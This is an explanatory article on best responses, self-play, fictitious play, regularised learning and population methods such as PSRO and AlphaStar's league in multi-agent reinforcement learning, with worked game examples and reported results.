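# Best-Response and Self-Play Methods in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning, and When an Agent Should Not Play a Best Response

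## What is a best response, and what does it take for granted?

In game theory, a player's best response is the policy that earns it the most when every other player's policy is fixed. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, to train agents that approximate best responses in games too large to solve exactly. DeepMind's AlphaStar, for example, trained against a growing league of other versions of itself and in 2019 ranked above 99.8 percent of human players of the strategy game StarCraft II, according to Yang and Wang's *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective* (2020). Whether an agent that can find a best response should play it depends a good deal on what the definition assumes.

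### Games and policies

A game, in the technical sense, is any situation in which several players act and what each one gets depends on what all of them do. Chess and auctions are both games. The simplest games have a single round, in which the players choose their actions at the same time and a table gives each player a numerical reward. Larger games run over many steps and have a state, such as the position on a board, that changes as the players act. Part of that state may be hidden from some players, as in card games.

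A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for everything the player may have observed. In rock-paper-scissors, "always play rock" is a policy, and so is "play each move a third of the time". Game theorists usually call a policy a "strategy". A player's expected return is the total reward it collects over a game, averaged over chance events and all players' random choices, sometimes with later rewards counted for less.

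Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, classify games by how the players' rewards relate. In a zero-sum game the rewards always add up to zero, so with two players one side's gain is the other's loss. Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum if a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. A general-sum game has no such restriction. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. In Albrecht and colleagues' version, both players get −1 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator −5.

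### Best response and Nash equilibrium

Write πᵢ for the policy of player i, π₋ᵢ for the policies of everybody else, and Uᵢ for player i's expected return. The set of best responses is then

BRᵢ(π₋ᵢ) = argmax over πᵢ of Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

where "argmax" picks out the policy, or policies, at which the return is largest. There may well be more than one. Against an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, every policy earns 0 on average, and so every policy is a best response.

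At least in a one-round game, there is always a best response that involves no randomising. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that when the other players' strategies are fixed, the return from a mixture of actions is a weighted average of the returns from the separate actions, which cannot exceed the largest of them. Mixing therefore gains nothing against opponents who will not change their strategies, but it can help against opponents who might.

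A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. To check for one, we fix the other players' policies and ask whether the remaining player could do better, then repeat this for each player. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a reward of 0 instead of −1 if the other player cooperates, and −3 instead of −5 if the other player defects. Defection is the best response either way, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. In rock-paper-scissors, no pair of fixed moves is an equilibrium, because at least one player can always gain by switching. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal probabilities.

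John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game of this one-round kind has at least one equilibrium, but a game may have several, and some may be better for the players than others. Albrecht and colleagues give an example in which two players each pick A or B, and both receive 10 if they match and 0 otherwise. Both picking A is an equilibrium, and so is both picking B. Both choosing by coin toss is also an equilibrium, but it yields an average of only 5 each.

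### Freezing the other players

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that finds good policies by trial and error. An agent observes the state of its environment and acts, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. Over many attempts, an algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that led to higher returns. This loop is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the present state and action are enough to predict what comes next. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover returning to base. A steep slope takes the rover straight home half the time, for a reward of 10, and destroys it the other half, for −10. A longer route gives a reward of −1 for each day of driving and carries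 some risk of getting stuck. The rover isn't given these rewards and probabilities, so it has to try both routes many times. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to represent the policy, or the estimated value of each action, when there are too many states to list.

A Markov decision process has one agent in it and a game has several. But once the other players' policies stop changing, those players are, for the learner, just another part of the environment, like the loose ground on the rover's slope. Garrido-Merchán states the exact version. Suppose that every other player follows a fixed policy that depends only on the current state. Then the probability that the learner's action aᵢ in state s leads to state s′ is

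Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ over a₋ᵢ of [ Πⱼ πⱼ(aⱼ | s) ] · T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Here a₋ᵢ ranges over the other players' possible joint actions, the product in brackets is the probability of each one, and T is the game's transition function. Averaging the game's reward in the same way gives the learner's reward. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process whose optimal policy is a best response to the frozen players.

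This means that an unmodified single-agent algorithm can search for best responses. The learner does not need to know the rules of the game or the other agents' policies, provided it can play against them often enough. It generally finds an approximate best response, and a better one may exist. The shortfall can be small. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks against fixed opponents in Liar's Dice and Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker. The learned responses won between 86 and 97 percent as much as the exact best responses. However, these games are small enough for a computer to find the exact answer, and the percentages may not hold in larger games.

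A fixed policy can still react to the other player. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the policy "tit-for-tat" cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The reduction still works if the state includes whatever the opponent's policy depends on, here the learner's own previous move. With the payoffs above, steady cooperation against tit-for-tat earns −1 in each round, while steady defection earns 0 once and then −3 in every later round. If the learner weights each round more than a third as much as the one before, cooperating throughout is the best response. A single-agent algorithm can discover this without any notion of reciprocity.

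Finding a best response is harder when the learner cannot see what the opponent's behaviour depends on. Garrido-Merchán shows that the learner then faces a partially observable problem, in which it must infer the hidden part from what it has seen. The same happens in methods that train against a population, because the learner does not know which policy from a stored set its opponent is using. According to *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026), this problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process if the learner remembers everything it has observed and done so far in the game.

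If the other agents are learning at the same time, the probabilities in the formula change while the learner is still estimating them, and the guarantees of the single-agent algorithm no longer apply.

### Paper against a player who favours rock

Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 40 percent of the time and paper and scissors 30 percent each. If that policy never changes, the other player is choosing among three actions, each with a fixed average reward.

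| Move | Wins | Loses | Average reward per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Paper | 40% | 30% | +0.1 |
| Scissors | 30% | 40% | −0.1 |

The best response is to play paper every time, even though the bias is slight, because playing rock or scissors in any game lowers the average payoff below 0.1. A learner that did not know the percentages could find this out by playing, but the results of single games vary so much that it would need roughly five hundred tries of each move before paper's lead over rock reached twice its standard error.

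Such an opponent is realistic. In *Neural decoding of competitive decision-making in Rock–Paper–Scissors* (Moerel, Grootswagers and colleagues, 2025), 31 pairs of people played 480 games each, and rock was the most-played move for just over half of the participants. In the competitive task of *Communication and action predictability*, an experiment on how people coordinate and compete, participants chose rock 36.7 percent of the time, scissors 32.3 percent and paper 30.0 percent. Always playing paper against that mixture would earn about 0.04 per game. Language models can be much more lopsided. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six models on a version of matching pennies where equilibrium has one player choose each side half the time. When allowed to reason, all six chose the side with the largest prize in at least 95 percent of replies once that prize was big enough.

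If the opponent notices and switches to scissors, the player who always plays paper loses 1 in every game, ten times what that policy was earning per game before. A player who randomises equally would have earned nothing from the opponent's preference for rock, but would also lose nothing on average after the switch.

### Exploitability

Exploitability measures that exposure as the amount a best-responding opponent wins from a policy beyond the value of the game. The value of a two-player zero-sum game is the average return that a player can guarantee however the other plays, and in rock-paper-scissors it is 0. The equal mixture has exploitability 0, since nothing beats it on average. The 40/30/30 policy has exploitability 0.1, because playing paper against it wins 0.1 per game on average. "Always paper" has exploitability 1, the maximum in this game.

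So the best response to a mildly exploitable policy is itself maximally exploitable. This doesn't depend on the exact percentages. In a one-round game, a unique best response to a fixed opponent is deterministic, and Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that every deterministic policy in rock-paper-scissors is maximally exploitable.

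Papers report exploitability in different ways. For the pair in the example, one player always choosing paper and the other playing 40/30/30, the two players' exploitabilities are 1 and 0.1. Timbers and colleagues call the sum, 1.1, "NashConv" and use "exploitability" for the sum divided by the number of players, 0.55. Rudolph and colleagues also average over the two seats, whereas *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) uses "exploitability" for the sum. Figures from different papers can therefore differ by a factor of two for the same policies. Under any of these conventions, a pair of policies with a score of zero is a Nash equilibrium.

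Low exploitability provides a guarantee in a two-player zero-sum game. A player with exploitability 0 who takes each seat half the time at least breaks even on average against any opponent. High exploitability is less informative. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, though the first is clearly better. They suggest also looking at how hard it is to learn to beat a policy, for example by how much training it takes. Exploitability is much less meaningful outside zero-sum games, because an opponent who plays its own best response may do no harm, and in the matching game with A and B it even helps.

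The definition of a best response assumes that the player knows the others' policies, that those policies stay fixed, that the player can compute the optimum, and that the player's choice of policy does not change the others' policies. The next sections drop these assumptions one at a time.

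## How does self-play train an agent, and why can it go in circles?

An agent needs opponents to learn a best response, and strong ones are scarce. In self-play, the agent trains against copies of itself instead. The opponent's policy then changes whenever the learner's does, which breaks the assumption that a best response is learned against a fixed policy.

### The training loop

Training starts with a policy that moves more or less at random and plays a game against a copy of itself. The learning algorithm then makes the winner's moves a little more likely in the positions where they occurred, and the loser's moves a little less likely. The updated policy plays both sides of the next game, and the process repeats, often millions of times. Self-play needs no expert games. The opponent is always about as good as the learner, so neither side wins every time and the algorithm can learn from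 the results.

The best-known early success was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that estimated the expected outcome of a position. The program played both sides, scoring every legal move and choosing the one with the highest score. After each move, the algorithm shifted its earlier estimates towards the newest one, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. The first games, between two random players, could last several thousand moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal human play. After 200,000 games, a network that saw only the raw board had matched Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from expert games. Later versions, which also received some hand-designed features of the position, came close to the best human players. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against the former world champion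 Bill Robertie by one point.

DeepMind's AlphaZero combined self-play with search. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), a network takes a position and outputs a vector **p** of move probabilities and a prediction v of the result. A tree search uses both to look ahead, and it returns an improved set of move probabilities **π**, from which the program picks its move. Once the game has ended with result z (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

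l = (z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term brings the prediction closer to the real result, the second brings the network's move probabilities closer to the ones the search found, and the third keeps the parameters small. The new parameters then play the next games. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, promoted a new network only if it won 55 percent of its games against the best earlier one. AlphaZero dropped that test and always used the latest network. In 100-game matches, it beat the chess program Stockfish 28 times with 72 draws, and the shogi program Elmo 90 times with 8 losses. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), it was the first program to show that a general method could also be strong.

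### Why chess and Go suit self-play

In chess, both players see everything, so every position has a definite value under perfect play, whoever the opponent is. Suppose a policy repeatedly replaces itself with a best response to itself, and that this best response plays as well as possible even in positions the current opponent would avoid. One move from the end of the game, the best move does not depend on the opponent, so the policy plays those positions correctly after one round. Two moves from the end, the opponent's reply no longer changes, so the policy plays those positions correctly after the next round, and correct play spreads back towards the opening. Heinrich and Silver (2016) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* that repeated best responses reach a Nash equilibrium in finite two-player zero-sum games with full information. The argument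 also holds for games with dice, because the players can average over the rolls.

The zero-sum structure of these games also matters, because it guarantees that an equilibrium policy at least breaks even against every opponent. A program trained only against itself can therefore be safe against unfamiliar opponents, which is not guaranteed in a general-sum game.

Real programs visit only a tiny part of a large game, so the argument can fail in practice. Tesauro warns that, in a game without dice, self-play may explore a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that looks fine only because the copy plays it too. Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go. In backgammon, the dice lead players into varied positions. AlphaZero adds some variety by adding noise to the move probabilities that guide its search.

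### The cycle in rock-paper-scissors

If an agent learning rock-paper-scissors starts with rock and repeatedly replaces its policy with a best response to its last one, it moves to paper, then scissors, then back to rock, and never settles. Each version beats the one before it in every game, so win rates against the previous version would suggest steady progress even though exploitability stays at 1, the maximum.

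Smaller steps do not cure this. Let the 40/30/30 policy from the earlier example, against which paper wins on average and scissors loses, play itself. An idealised learning rule called replicator dynamics changes each action's probability π(a) in proportion to how far its expected payoff Q(a) exceeds the policy's average payoff:

dπ(a)/dt = π(a) · [Q(a) − Σ over b of π(b)Q(b)]

Paper becomes more common at the expense of scissors, which makes rock a losing move. Later scissors recovers because there is so much paper to beat, and then rock recovers too. In this game the three values of Q always sum to zero, and a policy's average payoff against its own copy is also zero, so the product of the three probabilities never changes. That product starts at 0.036, while the equal mixture has a product of 1/27, or about 0.037. The policy therefore circles the equilibrium forever without reaching it,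 and with steps of any finite size the circle slowly widens.

### Hidden information brings the cycle back

Rock-paper-scissors is a game of hidden information because each player moves without seeing the other's choice. In larger games of this kind, the best action depends on what the opponent probably holds, which depends on the opponent's policy.

In a poker game with a single bet, the pot holds 2 chips. Player A has either the best card or the worst, with equal probability, and player B has a card in between. A may bet 2 more chips, and B may then call or fold. If A bets only with the best card, B's best response is to fold to every bet. A's best response to that is to bet with the worst card as well. B should then call every time, after which A should stop bluffing, and the cycle repeats. At the equilibrium, A bets half the time when it has the worst card, and B calls half of the bets.

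Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, note that deterministic play is enough in turn-taking two-player zero-sum games with full information but theoretically unsound when information is hidden. The need for random play also makes training noisier. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a single agent's randomness is mostly exploration, which fades during training. In self-play with hidden information, the equilibrium itself is random, so the randomness persists and adds noise to the estimates of how good each action is, even when the learner can value every state exactly.

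The circling also occurs in games with more than one round. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) proved this in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* for a family of learning rules that includes replicator dynamics. In two-player zero-sum games with hidden information, if the equilibrium gives every action some probability, the policy repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to its starting point. The theorem assumes an idealised learner with exact payoffs and infinitely small steps, but practical learners can also do badly. Heinrich and Silver trained DQN, a standard single-agent algorithm, by self-play in Leduc poker. The final policy was highly exploitable, and so was the average of its behaviour over training.

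### Playing against past versions

The simplest remedy is to keep training against some older versions of the agent. OpenAI Five did this to learn Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map that each side sees only in part, and in 2019 it became the first program to beat the world champions of an esport. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the latest policy played itself in 80 percent of training games and an older version in the other 20 percent. This was meant to prevent what the team called "strategy collapse", in which an agent loses its skill against most opponents because a narrow set of tricks is enough to beat its latest predecessor.

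The system did not choose old versions evenly. Each past version i had a score qᵢ, and the probability pᵢ of meeting it was proportional to e to the power qᵢ. Every ten training iterations the current policy joined the pool with a score equal to the highest in it. When the learner beat version i, the score fell:

qᵢ ← qᵢ − 0.01 / (N pᵢ)

Here N is the size of the pool. If the learner lost, the score did not change. Versions that the learner always beat dropped out of training, while those that still sometimes won stayed in. Dividing by pᵢ makes a rarely chosen version lose more score per defeat, which compensates for its being chosen less often.

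OpenAI then opened the system to the public for four days. It won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games, although people had abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, and 29 teams beat it at least once. But the method isn't guaranteed to stop the cycling. In rock-paper-scissors, if the latest version always plays scissors and the older ones are evenly split, rock is still the best response to the 80/20 mixture, so the cycle would continue. In their Stratego paper, Perolat and colleagues call such methods helpful tricks that lack theoretical foundations and are hard to tune.

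### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, trains a player against the opponent's whole past, weighted evenly. In each round, the player chooses a best response to how often the opponent has made each move so far. Also in 1951, Julia Robinson proved that in two-player zero-sum games the players' average policies under fictitious play converge to an equilibrium.

A learner can apply this rule to its own history. Starting from rock, and switching moves whenever two are equally good, it plays rock once, paper twice, scissors three times, rock three times, and so on in threes. After 9 rounds it has played rock 4 times, paper twice and scissors 3 times. After 900 rounds the counts are 301, 299 and 300. The learner is still cycling, so its move in any round has an exploitability of 1, but the cycle averages out, and the average policy has an exploitability of 1/900.

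The zero-sum condition matters. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play can cycle forever in a general-sum variant of rock-paper-scissors, without the players' average strategies ever settling.

In a game with several steps, directly averaging the action probabilities of past policies can give the wrong policy. Suppose one past policy always folds in the first betting round, and another always stays in and raises in the second. Their average should raise every time it reaches the second round, because the policy that folds never gets there. The correct average therefore weights each policy, in each situation, by the probability that its own choices lead to that situation.

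### Learning the average with a second network

Heinrich and Silver's Neural Fictitious Self-Play (NFSP) applies this idea to deep reinforcement learning by training a network to imitate the agent's own past behaviour. Storing and running every past network would take a lot of memory and compute, and averaging their parameters does not work because the resulting network does not play the average of their policies.

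Each agent has two networks and two memories. One network uses reinforcement learning to estimate the value of each action from a memory of recent play against the other agents, so it learns an approximate best response to their average behaviour. The other network learns to predict which action the agent took in each situation. Its memory holds only moves the agent made while following its approximate best response, so this network learns the average of all the best responses so far. The agent records whole games as it plays them, so situations appear in this memory as often as the past policies reached them, which gives the correct weighting for the average.

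The agents have to mix their average policies with their best responses, because if they all played only their average policies, they would never record any best-response moves and could not update the average. In the experiments, each agent played its approximate best response in 10 percent of games and its average policy in the rest. The second memory was a "reservoir", which keeps a random sample of moves from all of training. When Heinrich and Silver replaced it with a window of recent moves, learning diverged.

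In Leduc poker, NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06, measured as the average payoff of a pair of best responses against the learned policies. In the full-sized game of limit Texas hold'em, it lost to the three best programs from a 2014 competition by between 14 and 52 thousandths of a big blind per hand, compared with 750 thousandths for a player who always folds. Population methods such as PSRO, the subject of the next section, store the past policies and do not have to learn their average.

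### Regularised self-play

With fictitious play, only the average policy converges. Last-iterate convergence, in which the current policy itself converges, suits deep learning better because training ends with a single network that can be used without averaging. In their 2020 paper, Perolat and colleagues gave the difficulty of averaging neural networks as a reason for seeking last-iterate convergence.

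Magnetic mirror descent, from *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022), gets there by adding two penalties to the policy update:

πₜ₊₁ = argmax over π of { E[qₜ(A)] − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, πₜ) }

Here qₜ(A) is the expected return of action A against the other player's current policy, averaged over the actions π would choose. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π(a) log(π(a)/ρ(a)), which is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they differ more.

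- The reward term, alone, would make the policy jump to a best response, as in the cycle from rock to paper.
- The first penalty pulls the policy towards a fixed reference policy ρ, the "magnet", with strength α. If ρ chooses all actions equally often, this amounts to a bonus for randomness. It is the part that stops the circling.
- The second penalty keeps the new policy close to the last one, πₜ. A smaller step size η allows a smaller change. Without it the policy would jump to a slightly randomised best response, and when α is small those jumps can swing as far as the original cycle.

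The update also has a direct formula:

πₜ₊₁ ∝ [πₜ · ρ^(αη) · exp(η qₜ)]^(1/(1+αη))

The exponential raises the probability of actions that are doing well, and the outer exponent pulls the policy back towards the reference. With α and η both at 0.2 and an equal mixture as the reference, the 40/30/30 policy becomes roughly 39.7/30.7/29.6 after one update against itself. Paper gains probability, as before, but the policy also moves a little closer to the equilibrium. Each update closes about 3 percent of the gap, whereas with α set to 0 the gap widens by about 0.7 percent per update.

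Sokota and colleagues proved that the current policies converge exponentially fast in one-round two-player zero-sum games if the step size is small enough relative to α. Their proof for games with several steps needs a special representation of policies. Deep reinforcement learning would instead apply the update separately at each decision. This version has no such proof, but it converged in tests on four small games.

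The policies converge to an equilibrium of the penalised game, known as a quantal response equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors this is the equal mixture, which is also the Nash equilibrium of the original game, but in general a quantal response equilibrium is not a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Holeček and Lisý (2026) stress in *NashDreamer* that a fixed reference policy therefore always leaves some exploitability. Gradually reducing α during training can remove it, as can letting the reference policy trail behind the current one. In Sokota and colleagues' small games, both methods made the current policy approach a Nash equilibrium.

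Regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), a close relative that Perolat and colleagues developed in the 2020 paper, is built on the moving reference. It puts the penalty into the reward:

rᵢ′ = rᵢ − α log(πᵢ(aᵢ) / ρᵢ(aᵢ)) + α log(π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ) / ρ₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ))

Each player loses reward for choosing an action more often than its reference policy does, and its opponent gains the same amount, so the game with these changed rewards is still zero-sum. The players learn in this game until their policies stop changing. Those policies become the new reference, and learning starts again. Measured by KL divergence, each round brings the final policies closer to a Nash equilibrium of the original game by at least as much as they moved from the previous reference. DeepMind's Stratego program DeepNash uses this loop with a deep network. The proof assumes exact calculations, which a network trained on sampled games can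 only approximate.

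## How do population methods build on best responses?

Fictitious play trains an agent against all its past policies, weighted equally. Population methods also keep the past policies, but they use the results of games between those policies to decide how often the learner should play against each one.

### Double oracle

The idea comes from a planning problem in McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*. In this zero-sum game, a robot picks a route and an adversary picks where to place sensors. A table of every route against every sensor layout would be enormous, but a standard planning algorithm can quickly find the best route for any given layout. Their method, now called double oracle, solves the game by repeatedly running an "oracle" for each player, a procedure that returns that player's best response. On the robot problem,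 they found it at least ten times faster than solving the whole game directly as a linear program.

The method is a loop:

1. Play every stored policy of one player against every stored policy of the other, and record the average payoffs in a table. This table is the meta-game, the small game of choosing one stored policy.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of the meta-game. It gives each player a meta-strategy, which is a probability for each of its stored policies.
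3. For each player, find a best response to the other's meta-strategy among all the policies of the full game.
4. If neither response earns more than the player's own meta-strategy does, stop. Otherwise add the responses to the store and return to step 1.

Step 3 searches the full game, so when it finds nothing better, neither player can gain by deviating and the two meta-strategies are a Nash equilibrium of that game. The loop must end because a finite game has finitely many deterministic policies and every round before the last adds at least one new one.

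In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with only rock, the loop takes three rounds.

| Round | Stored policies | Meta-strategy | Best response | Gain per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | always rock | paper | 1 |
| 2 | rock, paper | always paper | scissors | 1 |
| 3 | rock, paper, scissors | one third each | nothing better | 0 |

In round 2, the meta-strategy puts all its weight on paper, because paper beats rock and draws with itself. The best response is scissors, so the best responses have so far come in the same order as in the self-play cycle. A self-play agent would next respond only to scissors and return to rock. Double oracle still has all three moves in its store, so the equilibrium of the meta-game mixes them equally, and the cycle ends.

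The meta-strategy's exploitability stays at 1 until the last round, so stopping after round 2 would leave a policy as bad as "always rock". Mixing the stored policies, with one third rock and two thirds paper, would lose at most a third of a point per game on average. *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), describes a variant called anytime PSRO that trains against this kind of mixture, the one that does best when the opponent can best-respond with any strategy in the full game.

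### PSRO

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) adapted double oracle to deep reinforcement learning in a method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). The stored policies are neural networks, except the first, which moves at random. The payoffs in the table are averages over simulated games. To find a best response, the learner trains against a frozen opponent drawn from the meta-strategy at the start of each game.

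Because a learned response is approximate, the loop may stop before it reaches an equilibrium. Bighashdel and colleagues mention the term "resource-bounded Nash equilibrium" for this outcome, meaning a set of policies in which no player could find a better response with the available computing power.

PSRO can use any rule, called a meta-strategy solver, to choose the meta-strategy. Lanctot and colleagues showed that several older methods are the same loop with different solvers.

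| Method | Weight on the stored policies | Weight on the opponents' policies still in training |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated best response | all on the newest | none |
| Independent learning | none | all |
| Fictitious play | equal shares | none |
| Double oracle | an equilibrium of the meta-game | none |

In independent learning, each agent treats the others as part of its environment, even though they are learning too. Plain self-play is independent learning in which all the agents share one network. OpenAI Five played 80 percent of its training games against its current policy and the rest against past versions of itself.

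Fictitious play weights all its past strategies equally, without using a payoff table, so it can change the weights only by adding copies. In rock-paper-scissors, once it has added rock and paper, it responds to an even mixture of the two. The best response is paper, so it adds a second copy. Double oracle uses the payoff table to move all the weight to paper at once.

A learner that trains only against the equilibrium may never face some of the stored policies. In round 2 of the example, it never meets rock, so it can learn a policy that loses to rock, such as scissors. In large games with many stored policies, the equilibrium may give most of them no weight. Lanctot and colleagues therefore used a solver called projected replicator dynamics. It runs the replicator equation from the previous section on the meta-game, but keeps the probability of every policy at or above γ/(K+1), where K+1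 is the number of policies. With γ at 0.4 and ten policies, each gets at least 4 percent of the training games. In Leduc poker, 0.4 was the best setting for low exploitability, while 0.1 was the best for winning against fixed opponents.

### Changing partners in laser tag

Lanctot and colleagues also tested how much a policy depends on the particular agent it trained with, mainly in a game of laser tag on a grid. Each player sees only part of the map, mostly the area in front of it. A player scores one point by hitting the other twice with its beam, which sends the other back to a starting point. The player that was hit loses no points, so the game is not zero-sum.

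They repeated the same training several times, changing only the random seed. Every run produced a policy for player 1 and a policy for player 2. They then paired each player 1 with each player 2 and recorded the combined score, averaged over 100 games. If D is the average for pairs from the same run and O the average for pairs from different runs, the proportional loss is

R₋ = (D − O) / D

On the smallest map, independent learners scored 30.44 with the partner they had trained with and 20.03 with a partner from another training run, a drop of 34.2 percent. The drop was larger on bigger maps, where each player sees a smaller part of the game.

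| Map | Loss for independent learners | Loss for the population method |
|---|---|---|
| small2 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| small3 | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| small4 | 71.7% | 15.0% |

For small3, the average scores printed next to these percentages give losses of about 61 and 13 percent instead, but the pattern is the same.

The population method in this test was deep cognitive hierarchies (DCH), a parallel approximation of PSRO. It fixes the number of rounds, or levels, in advance (ten here) and trains the policies for all of them at once. Each policy trains against slightly outdated copies of the other policies at its own level and below. On small4, DCH agents scored 18.72 with their own training partners, a little less than the 20.15 that independent learners scored with theirs. With partners from other runs, DCH agents scored 15.90 and independent learners scored 5.71.

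Most of this benefit came from the first few levels. On small4, the loss was 24.6 percent with three levels, 15.6 percent with five and 15.0 percent with ten. Playing the full mixture was also better than playing only the top-level policy on two of the three maps. The top-level policy alone lost 14.7, 27 and 11.8 percent on the three maps.

In two other games on the same kind of grid, independent learners lost little reward with new partners, only 0.3 percent in a game about collecting apples and 2.2 percent in one about reaching a destination. The researchers suggest these games need little coordination. A policy probably overfits to its partner only when the best action depends heavily on what the partner does.

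### Leduc poker

The second test compared PSRO and DCH with Neural Fictitious Self-Play (NFSP) in Leduc poker. Exploitability was measured by NashConv, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. The two population methods reduced exploitability faster at first but then levelled off, and NFSP ended up less exploitable.

Lanctot and colleagues suggest that the difference between NFSP and PSRO lies in where each method randomises. NFSP's average network learns a probability for each action in each situation, while PSRO randomises only once, when it picks a whole policy at the start of the game. If only one of ten stored policies ever raises twice in a row, an opponent who knows the population and sees two raises can tell which policy it is facing. That policy may be nearly deterministic, which would make its next moves easy to predict. Extensive-form double oracle,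 a variant that randomises separately at each decision, avoids this problem.

The ranking reversed against fixed opponents. PSRO and DCH won more than NFSP against a random player, and did better against two strategies from a standard poker-solving algorithm stopped after 500 iterations. The researchers attribute this to the responses, which were trained to exploit flaws in particular opponents and could adapt during a hand. NFSP is therefore the better choice when the opponent may be a best response, and PSRO is better when the opponents are likely to have weaknesses like those of the strategies in its population.

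### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's AlphaStar used a population on a much larger scale. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) calls this population a league. StarCraft II has many strategies that beat each other in cycles, and a good new strategy may need thousands of precise actions to succeed. All agents therefore started from a network trained to imitate human games, and they were penalized during later training for straying too far from it.

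The league differs from PSRO in that its agents do not wait for an equilibrium of a payoff table. They keep learning throughout, and the system regularly stores frozen copies of them as extra opponents. Each type of agent draws its opponents in its own way:

- **Main agents** are the ones that eventually play against people. They play some games against current main agents, as in self-play, and the rest against stored players. The more often a stored player beats the main agent, the more often the agent meets it. The researchers call this prioritised fictitious self-play.
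- **Main exploiters** play only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- **League exploiters** play against all the stored players, to find weaknesses that the whole league shares.

An exploiter only has to beat its targets, so it can rely on a trick that would fail against other opponents. The system periodically resets both kinds of exploiter to the network trained on human games, which encourages them to find different tricks. When an exploiter succeeds, its frozen copy stays in the league, and the prioritising rule keeps matching the main agents against that copy until they learn to beat it.

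The full league had 12 learning agents, with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each of the game's three playable races. Training took 44 days, used 32 of Google's specialised AI chips per agent, and produced almost 900 stored players.

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of this design in a smaller setup with one map, one match-up of races and 10 billion training steps. They first compared ways of choosing opponents, using only main agents. The table shows each agent's strength as an Elo rating, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of games. It also shows the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training. This rate falls when an agent forgets how to beat old opponents.

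| Opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 1519 | 46% |
| Past versions, equally often | 1143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1273 | 70% |
| Half self-play, half prioritised | 1540 | 71% |

Self-play was almost as strong as the mixture but forgot more. Training only on past versions prevented the forgetting but learned more slowly.

Exploiters made a larger difference. The rating rose from 1540 with main agents alone to 1693 with main exploiters and to 1824 with league exploiters as well. By the Elo formula, the agent from the complete league would win about 84 percent of games against the one from the league without exploiters. A measure of how hard the whole league is to exploit rose from 6 percent to 35 and then 62 percent. Human data mattered even more. An agent trained without it reached a rating of only 149, below the easiest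 built-in computer opponent.

In the full training run, the main exploiters became less successful over time, and an equilibrium over all the stored players put most of its weight on recent ones. Both results suggest steady progress rather than cycling. The matches against people are weaker evidence of robustness because AlphaStar played anonymously, so its opponents could not prepare for it. Vinyals and colleagues note that these matches do not show how exploitable it would be in repeated play. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023) reports that training exploiters to pursue specific goals made them much better at finding weaknesses.

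### What the loop costs

Every round of PSRO needs a separate reinforcement learning run for each player. Each round also enlarges the payoff table, which has Kⁿ entries when each of n players has K stored policies. Each entry is an average over many simulated games. With ten policies per player, the table has 100 entries in a two-player game and a million in a six-player game.

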